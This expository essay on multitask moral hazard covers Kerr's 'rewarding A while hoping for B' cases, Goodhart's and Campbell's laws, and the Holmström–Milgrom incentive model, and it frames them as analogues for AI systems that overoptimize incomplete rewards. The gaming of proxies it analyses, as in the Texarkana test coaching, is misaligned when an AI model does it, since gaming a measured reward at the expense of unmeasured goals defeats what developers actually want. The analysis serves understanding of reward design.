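# Multitask moral hazard and the overoptimization of incomplete rewards in AI

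## Rewarding one thing while hoping for another: cases and folk wisdom

Economists use the term "multitask moral hazard" for an incentive problem in jobs with several parts. When pay depends on only some of the parts, workers tend to focus on those and neglect the rest. Management writers collected examples in the 1970s, and the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled the problem mathematically in 1991. AI researchers have since encountered a similar problem, in which training a system to raise a numerical score does so at the expense of something the developer cares about but the score leaves out.

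The usual example is a teacher. Suppose a school district pays a fourth-grade teacher a salary plus a bonus for every point her pupils' average rises on a state test of reading and mathematics. The district wants children who can read and calculate, but it also wants them to write well, get along with one another and stay curious after the test is over, none of which the test measures. The teacher's hours are fixed, and an hour of practice on test questions raises her pay a little while an hour on a science project doesn't, so she drops some of the projects.

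Economists call the district the principal, the party who wants something done, and the teacher the agent, the party who acts for it. An AI system can also be an agent. The district can't sit in on every lesson, so it can't simply pay for good teaching. This is moral hazard, the incentive problem that arises when the principal can't fully observe what the agent does. The true objective is everything the district values in the outcome, properly weighted. The test score is a proxy, the measure that determines the teacher's bonus. It is an incomplete proxy because it leaves out unmeasured attributes that the district values, such as curiosity and good writing. The incentive strength is the bonus per point. When the teacher replaces projects with drill, economists call it effort substitution. The multitask problem is moral hazard in a job like hers, with several activities that the principal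 measures unequally well.

Even if the teacher doesn't cheat and works harder than she did before the bonus, the children may still lose something the district wanted for them.

### Kerr's cases

Steven Kerr, an American professor of management, published a collection of such cases in 1975 and updated it twenty years later in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995). He acknowledges that his premise is hardly controversial: people find out which activities are rewarded and then do those, or pretend to, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". His cases show how many institutions nevertheless reward one kind of behavior while hoping for another.

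Kerr's account of universities is the closest to the example of the teacher with the bonus. Society hopes that professors will teach well, but universities, especially large and prestigious ones, reward them almost entirely for research. A few good teachers win prizes, which bring little money and brief prestige, and universities seldom penalize bad teaching. Publications also help professors find jobs at other universities, while teaching is harder to document and helps much less. Kerr argues that it is therefore rational for professors to spend their time on research, even if their students are worse off.

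The most detailed case comes from the group health claims division of a large insurance company in the eastern United States. The firm wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Policyholders complained when they were underpaid but mostly kept quiet when they were overpaid. A doctor's statement often left it unclear which of two operations the patient had had, and writing back to ask would have lowered the percentage of claims paid within two days, which the firm also tracked. New employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Because the complaint count caught mainly underpayments, a clerk could improve it by overpaying more often, which cost the firm money.

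Doctors face similarly lopsided incentives. A doctor who declares a sick person well risks guilt, embarrassment and a malpractice suit, while one who declares a well person sick risks little and may gain a steady customer. In the 1995 version, Kerr adds figures from Broward County, Florida, where three court-appointed experts examined any elderly or disabled person facing a competency hearing. A psychiatrist earned $325 for finding the person incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent. The person's court-appointed attorney earned $325 for losing the case and $175 for winning it. Of the 598 proceedings begun and completed in the county in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity.

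That is 95 percent, but the figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because there is no rate under a flat fee to compare it with. Such cases presumably reach a court mostly when the incapacity is fairly plain, so the rate might have been high under a flat fee too.

Kerr's boldest case compares American soldiers in the Second World War and Vietnam. A soldier in the Second World War could go home when his side had won, so obeying an order to take a hill served his own wish to get home. A soldier in Vietnam went home at the end of his tour, however the war was going, and a mutineer was far more likely to get rest and rehabilitation than punishment. Kerr asks whether the army hadn't in effect rewarded disobedience. Perhaps it had, but the two wars differed in so many other ways that comparing them can't show how much of the indiscipline came from the rotation system.

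Only some of these cases are multitask problems. The professor, the teacher, and the college basketball player who shoots when he should pass because professional teams look at scoring statistics all have limited time or chances, and one use of them is more visible than another. In Broward County, the fee rewarded the wrong verdict, and nobody neglected a second task. In Vietnam, the reward didn't depend on performance at all. The "folly" is therefore a wider category than the multitask problem, and a model of the multitask problem doesn't explain all of it.

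Kerr names four causes. The first is that managers like simple numerical standards, which can work in the predictable parts of an organization but displace its goals elsewhere. Managers also give too much weight to what they can easily see. A home run is more visible than a hit that advances another runner, and team-building is hard to see at all. The third cause is hypocrisy, in which the rewarder is actually getting the behavior it wanted, as with judges who promise to be tough on crime while defense attorneys largely fund their campaigns. Finally, fairness sometimes outranks efficiency, as when an army sends soldiers home after a fixed tour to spread the risk. Better measurement would not reduce hypocrisy, and it would do little about a deliberate choice of fairness.

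### What the 1995 version leaves out

Nearly all of this is argument by anecdote. The 1975 version also included some data, which Kerr recalls adding as part of a compromise after the reviewers disliked the manuscript's tone and the journal's editor had to break a tie between them. The data came from a questionnaire that asked employees at a manufacturing company in the American Midwest how much approval or disapproval they could expect for various actions. In one division, about a third of the staff below the senior levels expected approval for agreeing with the boss, going along with the majority and similar behavior. The division's managers had been complaining about exactly that sort of conformity. But the survey measured only what employees at one firm believed about their superiors, and didn't tie those beliefs to anyone's pay or actions.

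The 1995 reprint drops the survey and the cases about orphanages, rehabilitation centers and pollution. Its postscript describes the original table as "condensed and summarized", but the reprinted table contains no responses, percentages or sample sizes. It only pairs six things that managers hope for, such as teamwork, with six that they reward, such as individual effort.

Kerr also changed his verdict on the insurer's merit raises, a smaller change that matters more for the theory. The claims division gave annual raises of 5 percent to at most two "outstanding" workers in each section, 4 percent to nearly everybody else, and 3 percent to people whose negligence might have got them fired at another company. In 1975 Kerr judged that this flat scale neutralized the problem with the accuracy measure. In 1995 he wrote that it made the situation worse, but his reasoning fits the earlier verdict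 better. He says that many employees were indifferent to the higher raise because the difference was only one percentage point, and that they tended to ignore the norm about paying doubtful claims. They responded instead to a rule that took away the whole raise after three absences or late arrivals in six months, so the firm got attendance rather than the performance it hoped for.

Kerr's later article *Organizational Rewards* describes one of the world's largest insurance companies, possibly the same one, where poor measures did little harm for many years because the rewards were too small to be worth chasing. When the company made the rewards more attractive without changing the measures, employees started to compete destructively with one another and game the numbers. If the story is right, a bad measure does more damage when more pay depends on it. This point about the strength of incentives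 is separate from the quality of the measure. In the Holmström–Milgrom model, it becomes a result about when weak incentives are best.

### The case for rewarding A anyway

Kerr treats the gap between what an organization rewards and what it hopes for as a defect that a competent manager would remove. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a perfectly consistent reward system would then do harm. They describe three such situations. First, a police department may present itself as a crime-fighting force while much of its useful work is closer to social work, and a chief who rewarded only crime-fighting would hurt both the force and the citizens. Second, in a period of great change, such as the environmental clean-up of Eastern Europe, a government may have to support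 a badly polluting factory for a while to achieve a cleaner environment later. Third, in a matrix organization, an employee answers to one manager for a product and to another for a function, and the two managers' demands can never fully agree.

Of Kerr's examples, the argument weakens the university case most. A university wants both research and teaching, the two compete for the same hours, and no bonus scheme will remove that conflict. Paying for research and relying on conscience for teaching may be tolerable, at least where faculty are conscientious. The argument also weakens the military case, because rotation served a second goal that Kerr acknowledges, the fair sharing of risk. It probably weakens the pollution case in the 1975 version as well. The insurer is a mixed case. The firm wanted speed as well as accuracy, and working quickly meant some overpayment, but that hardly excuses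 an accuracy measure that ignored overpayment. The argument doesn't weaken the Broward County case, because it is hard to think of a second public goal that a county serves by paying lawyers more when their clients lose.

This dispute rests on a disagreement about people. Kerr grants that some soldiers will be patriotic and some employees will care about doing their job well without any formal reward, but he says the rewarder is then "only a fortunate bystander". Boettger and Greer think that asking an organization to eliminate inconsistent demands is impossible and demeaning to the people in it, so they would rather train people to handle such demands. Manzoni (2008), in *On the folly of hoping for A*, makes the related complaint that writers on accounting and control after Kerr had reduced the reward system to incentive pay and stopped looking at the other ways a firm shapes behavior. He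 adds that an intense effort to align people through incentives may be self-fulfilling, presumably because employees come to work only for the money when a firm treats them as if they already do.

How much of this matters for the teacher depends on how much effort she would put into the unmeasured attributes without a bonus, which none of these writers estimates.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

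Outside management, people usually know the problem as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed it to describe monetary policy rather than workers' pay. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply. Each chose the measure of it that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income, and hoped to control inflation by controlling that measure. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) being struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he proposed the law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

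Goodhart meant the line more or less as a joke. He says it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and contrasts it in this respect with the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued that people change their behavior when the authorities change the method of control, so relationships estimated under the old method stop holding. Goodhart thinks his own law is somewhat more general, because the authorities also respond to a target. Once they have announced one, they have a reason to ignore manipulation that lets them declare success. In an interview for the book *Tickbox*, quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he said he is better known for this throwaway line than for maybe hundreds of serious articles.

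Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that the law concerns genuine regularities that depend heavily on the institutions of the period the data come from, not spurious correlations. Most people, however, know the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the spread of audit through British universities. Goodhart's example in Sydney was a correlation between money and income, and it didn't require anyone to be working for a bonus. By 1997, the subject had become people under assessment.

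The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion through program evaluation, and may have done so first. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, the year before the Sydney meeting. According to Campbell's law, the more a quantitative indicator is used to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

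The second part of Campbell's wording is the part that matters for the multitask problem, because it covers harm to what is being measured. Goodhart's and Strathern's wordings cover only the measure. If teachers found a trick that raised scores and took no time, the district would lose a source of information but the children would learn as much as before, whereas with effort substitution the children learn less of something.

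Campbell also described a real version of the teacher's bonus, an experiment in Texarkana in which contractors gave undereducated children supplementary teaching for fees that depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. They defended themselves by saying that the agreed goal was higher scores on that one test, but that goal was only a proxy for the true objective. He thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators as long as teachers were aiming at general competence.

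Campbell's other examples suggest that changing the measure may not solve the problem. When Soviet planners judged factories by the monetary value of output, factories made a single product to avoid retooling. A nail factory made the largest nails when it was judged by weight and the smallest when it was judged by the number of items. When an employment office rated its staff by cases handled, they conducted quick, useless interviews. When it rated them by the number of people placed, they concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed the service. Campbell took this evidence seriously but fairly called it "predominantly anecdotal".

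### Four mechanisms under one name

By 2018 the phrase "Goodhart's law" covered so many failures that it explained rather little. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) tried to separate them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their model, a principal (which they call a "regulator") cares about a goal *G* but can act only on a metric *M*, and accepts only states of the world in which *M* exceeds a threshold *c*. Raising *c* means optimizing harder. They distinguish four ways in which *M* and *G* can diverge.

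In the regressional case, *M* equals *G* plus random noise, so the pupils with the highest scores got there partly by luck, and their scores overstate their ability. In the extremal case, hard selection leads into a region where the usual relationship between *M* and *G* no longer holds, as when wind gauges read too low in winds beyond their design limits. In the causal case, the principal's own intervention disrupts the relationship. For example, a teacher who trains general test-taking skill is likely to make scores on two tests less correlated than before. In the adversarial case, an agent with different goals disrupts the relationship, as in the possibly legendary story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

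The teacher with the bonus belongs in the adversarial category, because Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where a principal uses an incentive to change what the agent wants. "Adversarial" is a poor description of her, since she has no quarrel with the district and is only responding to her contract.

The mechanisms also differ in how much harm they do. In the simple regressional model, with normally distributed noise, a higher score still goes with higher ability on average. The principal gets less ability than the score indicates but still does better than by ignoring the score. Proxy overoptimization is worse because the proxy is raised past the point where the true objective starts to fall, and this kind of noise alone does not cause it.

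Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme has no separate category for an incomplete proxy. The closest case is a goal with several causes, only some of which the metric tracks, and they treat this mostly as extra noise or as too simple a model. They don't account for the teacher's limited hours. She takes the time for test drills from the part of the goal that the test doesn't track, so that part declines rather than varying randomly around its old level.

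### When, how much, and what to do

These writers make a convincing case that rewarding a proxy can go wrong, but they say much less about when it will. Professors with every incentive to neglect their students still teach, some of them very well, and the insurer in *Organizational Rewards* used bad measures for years without much trouble. The harm must therefore depend on conditions, which a list of failures can't reveal because it leaves out the cases where somebody rewarded A, hoped for B and got enough of both. The title of Schnedler's article in a labor economics journal, *When is it Foolish to Reward for A while Benefiting from B* (2008), poses the right question.

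These cases also leave the size of the distortion unknown. Kerr's figure for Broward County lacks a comparison, and Campbell's account of Texarkana doesn't separate the gains that came from learning from those that came from knowing the answers. Measuring the damage requires knowing what it costs the agent to move the proxy, which Goodhart's law doesn't specify. Goodhart himself later helped model a case where this cost is known. In *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) consider an algorithm that learns from clean data and then makes predictions about people who can manipulate their own data. The form of the manipulation cost determines the form of the error. If the cost rises with the square of the manipulation, the bias is proportional to the penalty that ridge regression, a common statistical technique, places on large coefficients.

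These writers disagree about the remedy. Kerr wants an organization to define the outcomes it wants, then measure them, then reward them. He insists that whatever can be clearly defined can be measured, and that "anything that can be measured can be rewarded." Once good measures are in place he favors strong rewards, and he says it takes a raise of 12 to 15 percent of base pay to get people to do what they otherwise wouldn't. The Soviet nail factories suggest, however, that a new measure may only move the distortion somewhere else. Campbell and many others hoped that combining several imperfect indicators would help, though V. F. Ridgway, whom Campbell cites, doubted it. Campbell also wanted outside watchdogs, having noticed that an outside evaluator uncovered the cheating in Texarkana. The insurer's experience points toward weaker rewards, at least until the measures improve. Boettger and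 Greer would put the effort into training people and leave part of the job outside the reward system.

A school district deciding how to pay teachers could find a story here to support a better test, a smaller bonus or no bonus. To choose among them, it would need to know when the harm occurs, how large it is and which change would reduce it. These are the questions to consider when reading the theories that follow.

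## The Holmström–Milgrom model: when weak incentives are best

Kerr collected examples of organizations that rewarded the wrong thing. Economists who studied incentives faced nearly the opposite puzzle of why most contracts reward hardly anything. Delays are common in kitchen remodeling and can hurt the homeowner badly, yet the builder's contract seldom includes a penalty for finishing late. Such a clause can't be too hard to write, because contracts for commercial buildings often contain one. Most employees also earn a fixed wage, even where the employer has decent data on their output.

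Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained the missing clauses by the parts of the job that such clauses would leave out. Their opening example was teacher bonuses, which American educators were debating at the time. Opponents of test-based pay argued that a flat salary would be better than a bonus for the few things a test can measure. The model gives conditions under which they are right.

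### Why one task was not enough

Earlier models gave the agent a single task. Suppose each unit of effort is worth 1 to the principal, and let α be the incentive strength. In Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, the best α in the one-task case is

α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

Here r is how much the agent dislikes risk, σ² is the variance of the error in the performance measure, and c″ is the rate at which her marginal cost of effort rises. A noisy measure makes her pay depend partly on luck, and the principal has to compensate her for that risk. If rσ² and c″ both equal 1, the best α is ½. If the measure has no error, the best α is 1, and the agent receives the full value of what she adds.

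In this model, a weak incentive is best only if the measure is noisy or the agent greatly dislikes risk. A completion date is about the least noisy measure in a building contract, so the homeowner should want a stiff penalty for lateness, and the model doesn't provide a good reason for her to do without one.

### Efforts, signals and surplus

The multitask model starts with a list of efforts, t = (t₁, …, tₙ), one for each activity in the job. For the teacher, t₁ might be the time she spends on the reading and arithmetic on the state test, and t₂ the time she spends on writing, projects and everything else the district wants. Her cost, C(t), is the fatigue, boredom and lost free time from these efforts, converted into money. The district's benefit from them, B(t), is the true objective.

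The district can't see t. It sees only a signal for each activity. In the simplest version, the signals are x = t + ε, where the errors ε are normally distributed with mean zero. The matrix Σ contains the errors' variances and covariances. An activity that nobody can measure has infinite error variance.

Pay is a linear function of the signals, w = α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ + β, or αᵀx + β in vector notation. The constant β is a salary, and each αᵢ is the strength of the incentive for one activity.

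Holmström and Milgrom assume a form of risk aversion (exponential utility) under which an uncertain income is worth its average minus ½r times its variance. The variance of the teacher's pay is αᵀΣα, so the contract is worth αᵀt + β − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα to her. The district, which they assume to be indifferent to risk, expects B(t) − αᵀt − β. When we add the two, the pay cancels:

total surplus = B(t) − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα

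The salary β has dropped out because it only divides the surplus between the two sides. They can therefore agree on the α that maximizes the surplus and settle the division separately. The constraint is that the teacher, not the district, chooses t.

The assumption that pay is linear needed a defense beyond convenience. In 1975 James Mirrlees had shown that if the agent chooses effort once and the errors are normally distributed, the principal can get as close as she likes to the ideal outcome by paying a fixed wage and punishing only extremely bad results, but extremely harshly. Holmström calls this contract wildly unrealistic and blames the assumption that the agent makes a single choice. Real agents see how they are doing and adjust. A salesperson who is hopelessly short of her monthly target, or has already met it, may push her remaining sales into the next month. A constant commission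 gives her no reason to do this, because each sale earns her the same amount however much she has already sold.

Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1987 that if the agent can adjust her effort continuously, a linear contract is best, and she responds to it with constant effort. The simple model with one choice of effort and linear pay therefore has the same solution as the more realistic model with continuous adjustment. They think the simple model fits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and they admit that they apply it beyond its natural range when they use it for longer periods.

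### Solving for the best contract

The agent raises each effort until its marginal cost equals what it pays, so αᵢ = Cᵢ, where Cᵢ is the derivative of C with respect to tᵢ. Substituting this into the surplus leaves an expression in t alone. Setting its derivative to zero gives B′ − α − r[Cᵢⱼ]Σα = 0, and therefore

α = (I + r[Cᵢⱼ]Σ)⁻¹B′

B′ is the list of marginal benefits, I is the identity matrix, and [Cᵢⱼ] is the matrix of second derivatives of the cost. C₁₂ is the rate at which the marginal cost of activity 1 rises as the agent does more of activity 2. If C₁₂ is positive, the activities are substitutes for the agent, as when both compete for the same limited time. If it is negative, they are complements, and doing more of one makes the other easier.

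When all such cross terms are zero and the errors are independent, the formula reduces to αᵢ = Bᵢ / (1 + rσᵢ²Cᵢᵢ), which is the one-task answer applied to each activity separately. Everything new in the model comes from the cross terms in the agent's cost. The cross terms in B don't appear in the formula. The bonus therefore depends directly on whether teaching reading makes it harder for the teacher to teach curiosity, but not on whether the two reinforce each other in the child's education.

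Now suppose that the district can measure only activity 1, as with the state test. The formula becomes

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The numerator is the district's net benefit from one more unit of t₁. The teacher is not paid for t₂, so she sets it where its marginal cost to her is zero. If t₁ rises by one unit, she changes t₂ by −C₁₂/C₂₂ units to keep that marginal cost at zero. The district gains B₁ directly from the extra unit of test teaching and loses B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ from the reduction in other teaching. The denominator is the usual adjustment for risk, with C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂ in place of c″. This term is the increase in α₁ needed for one more unit of t₁ once t₂ has adjusted.

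### A bonus that buys nothing

Let the teacher's cost be

C = ½(t₁ − 1)² + ½(t₂ − 1)² + ½(t₁ − 1)(t₂ − 1)

This is lowest at t = (1, 1). On a flat salary she does one unit of each kind of teaching, because up to that point she would rather teach than not. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1 and C₁₂ is ½, so the activities are substitutes. Let the district's benefit be B = t₁ + 2t₂, and let the test measure t₁ without error.

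The numerator of the formula is 1 − 2 × ½ = 0. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though the test is perfectly accurate and the district values what it measures.

Suppose the district pays α₁ = 1 anyway, as the one-task model recommends. The teacher solves (t₁ − 1) + ½(t₂ − 1) = 1 and (t₂ − 1) + ½(t₁ − 1) = 0, and moves from (1, 1) to about (2.33, 0.33). Test teaching more than doubles, so a district that looked only at scores would consider the bonus a great success. But the district's benefit is 2.33 + 2 × 0.33 = 3, the same as before the bonus. The teacher's cost has risen from 0 to about 0.67, which the contract must cover to keep her in the job, so the surplus falls from 3 to about 2.33.

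In this example, a bonus of α₁ gives a surplus of 3 − ⅔α₁², so the loss grows with the square of the bonus. A bonus of 0.1 reduces the surplus by less than 0.01, but a bonus of 1 reduces it by ⅔. This could explain why the insurer in Kerr's *Organizational Rewards* got into trouble only after it raised its rewards.

The flat salary is best only among the contracts the district can write. If it could measure both activities perfectly, it would pay 1 for the first and 2 for the second. The teacher would then choose (1, 3), and the surplus would be 5 instead of 3.

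The answer depends heavily on the sign of C₁₂. Suppose that preparing a reading lesson gives the teacher material for a writing lesson, so that doing more of one lowers the cost of the other. In the table, the benefit and the perfect test are the same as before, and only the last term of the cost function changes.

| | Substitutes (C₁₂ = ½) | Independent (C₁₂ = 0) | Complements (C₁₂ = −½) |
|---|---|---|---|
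| Effort with no bonus | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Effort at α₁ = 1 | (2.33, 0.33) | (2, 1) | (2.33, 1.67) |
| Surplus with no bonus | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Surplus at α₁ = 1 | 2.33 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Best α₁ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Surplus at the best α₁ | 3 | 3.5 | 5.67 |

With complements, the best bonus is twice what the measured activity is worth on its own, because the bonus also increases the unmeasured activity. The proxy is equally incomplete in all three columns, so whether it does harm depends on the agent's costs.

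In this example, the zero in the first column remains the best rate whenever a unit of t₂ is worth at least twice a unit of t₁ to the district. If the district valued writing and projects slightly less than that, a small bonus would be worthwhile. If it values them more, the calculated α₁ is negative. With B = t₁ + 3t₂ it is −½, which means charging the teacher for good scores. She could easily respond by letting the scores drop. Holmström and Milgrom point out that when an agent can freely lower her measured performance, the principal can't use negative rates, so the best available rate is zero.

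### Proof for the home contractor

A more extreme version of the model explains the missing penalty for lateness. In this version, the agent has one pool of attention and doesn't mind how he divides it between tasks. His cost, C(t₁ + t₂), therefore depends only on the total. It falls until the total reaches some positive amount t̄, then rises. Let t₁ be the attention the contractor gives to finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and t₂ the attention he gives to courtesy, care over details and helpful advice, which she can't (the paper numbers them the other way round). Both matter to her, but if t₂ is zero the job is worth nothing to her, so B(t₁, 0) = 0 however early he finishes.

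According to Proposition 1, the best linear contract for this job is a fixed fee. We can prove this by comparing the three kinds of rate she could set.

Under a fixed fee, α = 0. The contractor works for t̄ in total, where his cost is lowest, and is indifferent to how that time is divided. The homeowner asks for the division she likes best. It includes some of each activity, so B is positive, and the surplus is B at that division minus C(t̄).

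When α is positive, an hour on the schedule raises his pay, while an hour on anything else takes the same effort and doesn't, so he puts every hour into the schedule. The unmeasured attribute falls to its floor, the lowest value an attribute can take in a model, which here is zero. The job is then worth nothing, and the surplus is −C(t₁) − ½rα²σ². Since C is lowest at t̄, this surplus is at most −C(t̄), which is less than the surplus under the fixed fee.

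A negative α makes him neglect the schedule entirely. The homeowner then gets at most B(0, t̄) − C(t̄), and she could ask for the same division under the fixed fee without the cost of risk. So the fixed fee does at least as well as any negative rate, and strictly better than any positive one.

Risk aversion and measurement error enter only through the term ½rα²σ², and a fixed fee beats a positive rate even without that term. A fixed fee would therefore still be best if the contractor were indifferent to risk and his finishing date were recorded perfectly. On this account, commercial buildings differ because they are more standardized. The buyer can specify and check their quality, so a penalty for lateness no longer takes effort away from unmonitored work. Holmström and Milgrom also acknowledge another explanation, that homeowners often change the design and each change would void the deadline.

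Most activities can be measured at least roughly, and the model covers these too. If the homeowner wants some of each activity and the contractor cares only about the total attention he gives, the two rates must be equal, or he will drop the activity that pays less. Raising the rate for punctuality then requires raising the rate for quality by the same amount, which exposes more of his pay to the noise in the measure of quality. Suppose an extra unit of well-divided effort is worth 1, r and C″ are 1, and punctuality is measured without error. If the error variance for quality is 4, the best rate for both activities is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If punctuality were the only activity, the best rate would be 1. As the measure of quality gets noisier, the common rate falls toward zero.

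Piece rates in factories fit this pattern. They are fairly rare, and firms that use them tend to inspect quality carefully. Without inspection, workers paid by the piece would turn out many bad parts.

### What the result rests on

The proof depends on t̄ being positive, meaning that the contractor does some work without any incentive, whether for its own sake or from pride or habit. If he did none, the fixed fee would buy nothing and the argument would fail. Models with one task usually assume that an agent does no work without incentive pay, which is harmless because the amount of such work doesn't affect the best contract. With several tasks, the assumption can change which contract is best, because a fixed wage relies on the agent working without a bonus.

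Under the fixed fee, the contractor is indifferent to how he divides his time. The proof also depends on Holmström and Milgrom's assumption that he then follows the homeowner's wishes. If he slightly preferred carpentry to conversation, he would spend all of t̄ on carpentry. The fixed fee therefore works only if the agent is willing both to work and to be directed. Both assumptions are about people, and it isn't obvious that either carries over to an AI system.

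People on fixed wages may also not be indifferent between tasks. Holmström notes in his lecture that employees want to impress whoever decides on promotions, and that changing the accounting system can noticeably alter what they do. Some kinds of good performance are more visible than others, so ambition can distort effort much as a bonus does. If a head teacher publishes league tables of test scores, a teacher on a flat salary still has a reason to favor test preparation, so α is not effectively zero.

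The result also depends on the assumption that B is zero without the unmeasured activity. If courtesy were pleasant but dispensable, a homeowner in a great hurry might prefer to pay heavily for speed and put up with a rude contractor. Because the two activities are perfect substitutes, any positive rate for speed gets her all speed and no courtesy, so she must choose between paying a fixed fee and giving up t₂ altogether.

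That abruptness is hard to believe as a description of people. Taken literally, Proposition 1 implies that a bonus of one cent per point would make the teacher abandon every project. The smooth example, where the damage builds up gradually, is more plausible. Proposition 1 is best read as a limiting case that isolates the mechanism, and the general formula is a better guide to the effect of a bonus of a given size. Sudden failures are still possible in other versions of the model. Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, study a setting in which the best contracts are generally "fragile", meaning that a small change in conditions can make the agent's effort collapse.

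### Manipulated measures

So far the agent has moved effort between activities that are all of some use to the principal. The agent may also be able to raise the measure by doing something useless. Holmström and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes the answers to questions on the statewide test of basic skills to improve her performance rating.

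They remark that manipulation can take the place of measurement error in the model. For example, suppose the agent can add m to her measured performance at a personal cost of m²/2k, where a larger k means easier cheating. At incentive strength α she adds kα, which wastes kα²/2. The cost of risk in the one-task model is rσ²α²/2. If k equals rσ², these losses are identical, so the best incentive is the same whether the measure is noisy or easy to fake. The version with manipulation doesn't require anyone to be averse to risk, so the case for weak incentives also applies to large firms and other agents that can easily bear risk.

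Holmström's example in the lecture is the American bank Wells Fargo, which was known for prudence and customer service. It pushed branch managers hard to sell extra products to existing customers and measured their performance daily. As the targets tightened, some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. These sham accounts earned the bank only about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties. Thousands of employees, and eventually the chief executive, lost their jobs or resigned. Holmström first treats the sham accounts as an activity that raises the measure but is worth nothing to the bank. He corrects this in a note, because the damage to the bank's reputation gave them a large negative value. Such manipulation is one example of a misaligned proxy, a problem the economist George Baker was modeling at about the same time as Holmström and Milgrom developed their model.

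### Changing who owns the asset

Holmström thinks Kerr's article offers few alternatives to rewarding the wrong thing. The multitask model suggests several, because a principal can strengthen the incentive for an activity either by paying more for it or by lowering its opportunity cost. She lowers the opportunity cost by weakening the rewards of competing activities. When she can't measure the activity, this is her only option, but she doesn't have to use pay to do it.

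The principal can change who owns the asset the agent works with. The agent divides her attention between producing output, with expected benefit B(t₁), and looking after the asset, such as a machine, a shop or a brand, which changes its value by V(t₂). The principal can measure output with some error but cannot measure care. Assets are hard to value, which is why accountants usually depreciate them on a fixed schedule. Whoever owns the asset receives the change in its value. The agent is an employee if the firm owns it and an independent contractor if she does.

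Proposition 2 applies when the two activities together, at the effort an unpaid agent would give, are worth at least as much as the best the parties could get from either alone. As in the kitchen example, any commission on output would then make an employee neglect the machine, so a fixed wage is best. A contractor owns the machine, so without a substantial commission she would put too much effort into looking after it and produce too little. Strong incentives for output therefore go together with ownership. But the contractor bears the risk in the asset's value as well as the noise in the measure of output, so employment is better when the agent is very averse to risk or when the variance of either the asset's value or the output measure is large.

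Holmström and Milgrom use fast food as an example. Chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their outlets and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid at most 10 percent of sales in royalties and kept what remained after costs, while the manager of a company-owned outlet typically had no explicit incentive pay. The two kinds of outlet sold the same food in much the same way, so the difference in incentives is striking, and it is in the direction the model implies. But the chains chose which outlets to franchise, and the ones they kept may have differed in ways that also affected pay.

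They also cite studies of sales forces in the electronics industry. Manufacturers tended to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent representatives, where individual sales were hard to measure. Ownership explains this pattern if part of a salesperson's job is to build customers' goodwill and the employer owns that goodwill. But Holmström and Milgrom also offer another explanation: an employer can more easily stop its own staff from selling other firms' products. The data are consistent with both explanations, so they provide little reason to favor either one.

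Holmström did not always favor weak incentives inside firms. Before becoming an economist, he worked as a planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate, and proposed that its factories compete for investment funds in something like an internal market. He now thinks that such schemes are generally misguided, and that a firm's advantage lies partly in being able to combine weak incentives with other forms of control.

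A school district can't do much with ownership, since nobody can sell a teacher the future curiosity of her pupils.

### Restricting what else the agent can do

Rules are another substitute for pay. Holmström and Milgrom consider an employee with one job for the firm and a set of private activities, such as personal phone calls, that compete for her time. They assume the employer can ban an activity but can't ration it. An office can enforce a ban on personal calls far more easily than a limit of 2 percent of the working day.

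The employee continues each private activity until another hour of it is worth no more to her than the commission she would earn by working. Suppose an hour of the main job is worth 1 to the firm, and t hours of calls are worth 2√t to her. At a commission of α, she spends 1/α² hours on calls. If α is 1, she spends one hour, which is worth 2 to her, and the firm loses 1, so both sides gain by allowing calls. If α is 0.4, she spends 6.25 hours, which are worth 5 to her, and the firm loses 6.25, so both sides gain by banning calls and adjusting her salary. In this example, the ban becomes worthwhile once the commission falls below ½.

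In general, workers should have more freedom when their incentives are stronger. A salesperson on commission can be allowed to run errands in the afternoon because she bears the lost income herself. A bureaucrat on a fixed wage would lose nothing by doing the same, so the petty rules that restrict him may be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. People who work from home, where competing activities are most tempting, should depend more heavily on performance pay. An employer may also be right to ban the more valuable of two private activities if it is the one employees would overdo.

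Firms often give stronger incentives in riskier settings, which seems to contradict the model's prediction that a larger error variance should weaken them. Holmström attributes this observation to the economist Canice Prendergast, who argued that the risk in those settings concerns which action will pay off, not how well the firm can measure the result. The firm then has good reason to give the agent a strong incentive to use what she knows. Holmström adds that the multitask model can accommodate this. That is reassuring, but it also makes the model harder to refute with data on risk and pay.

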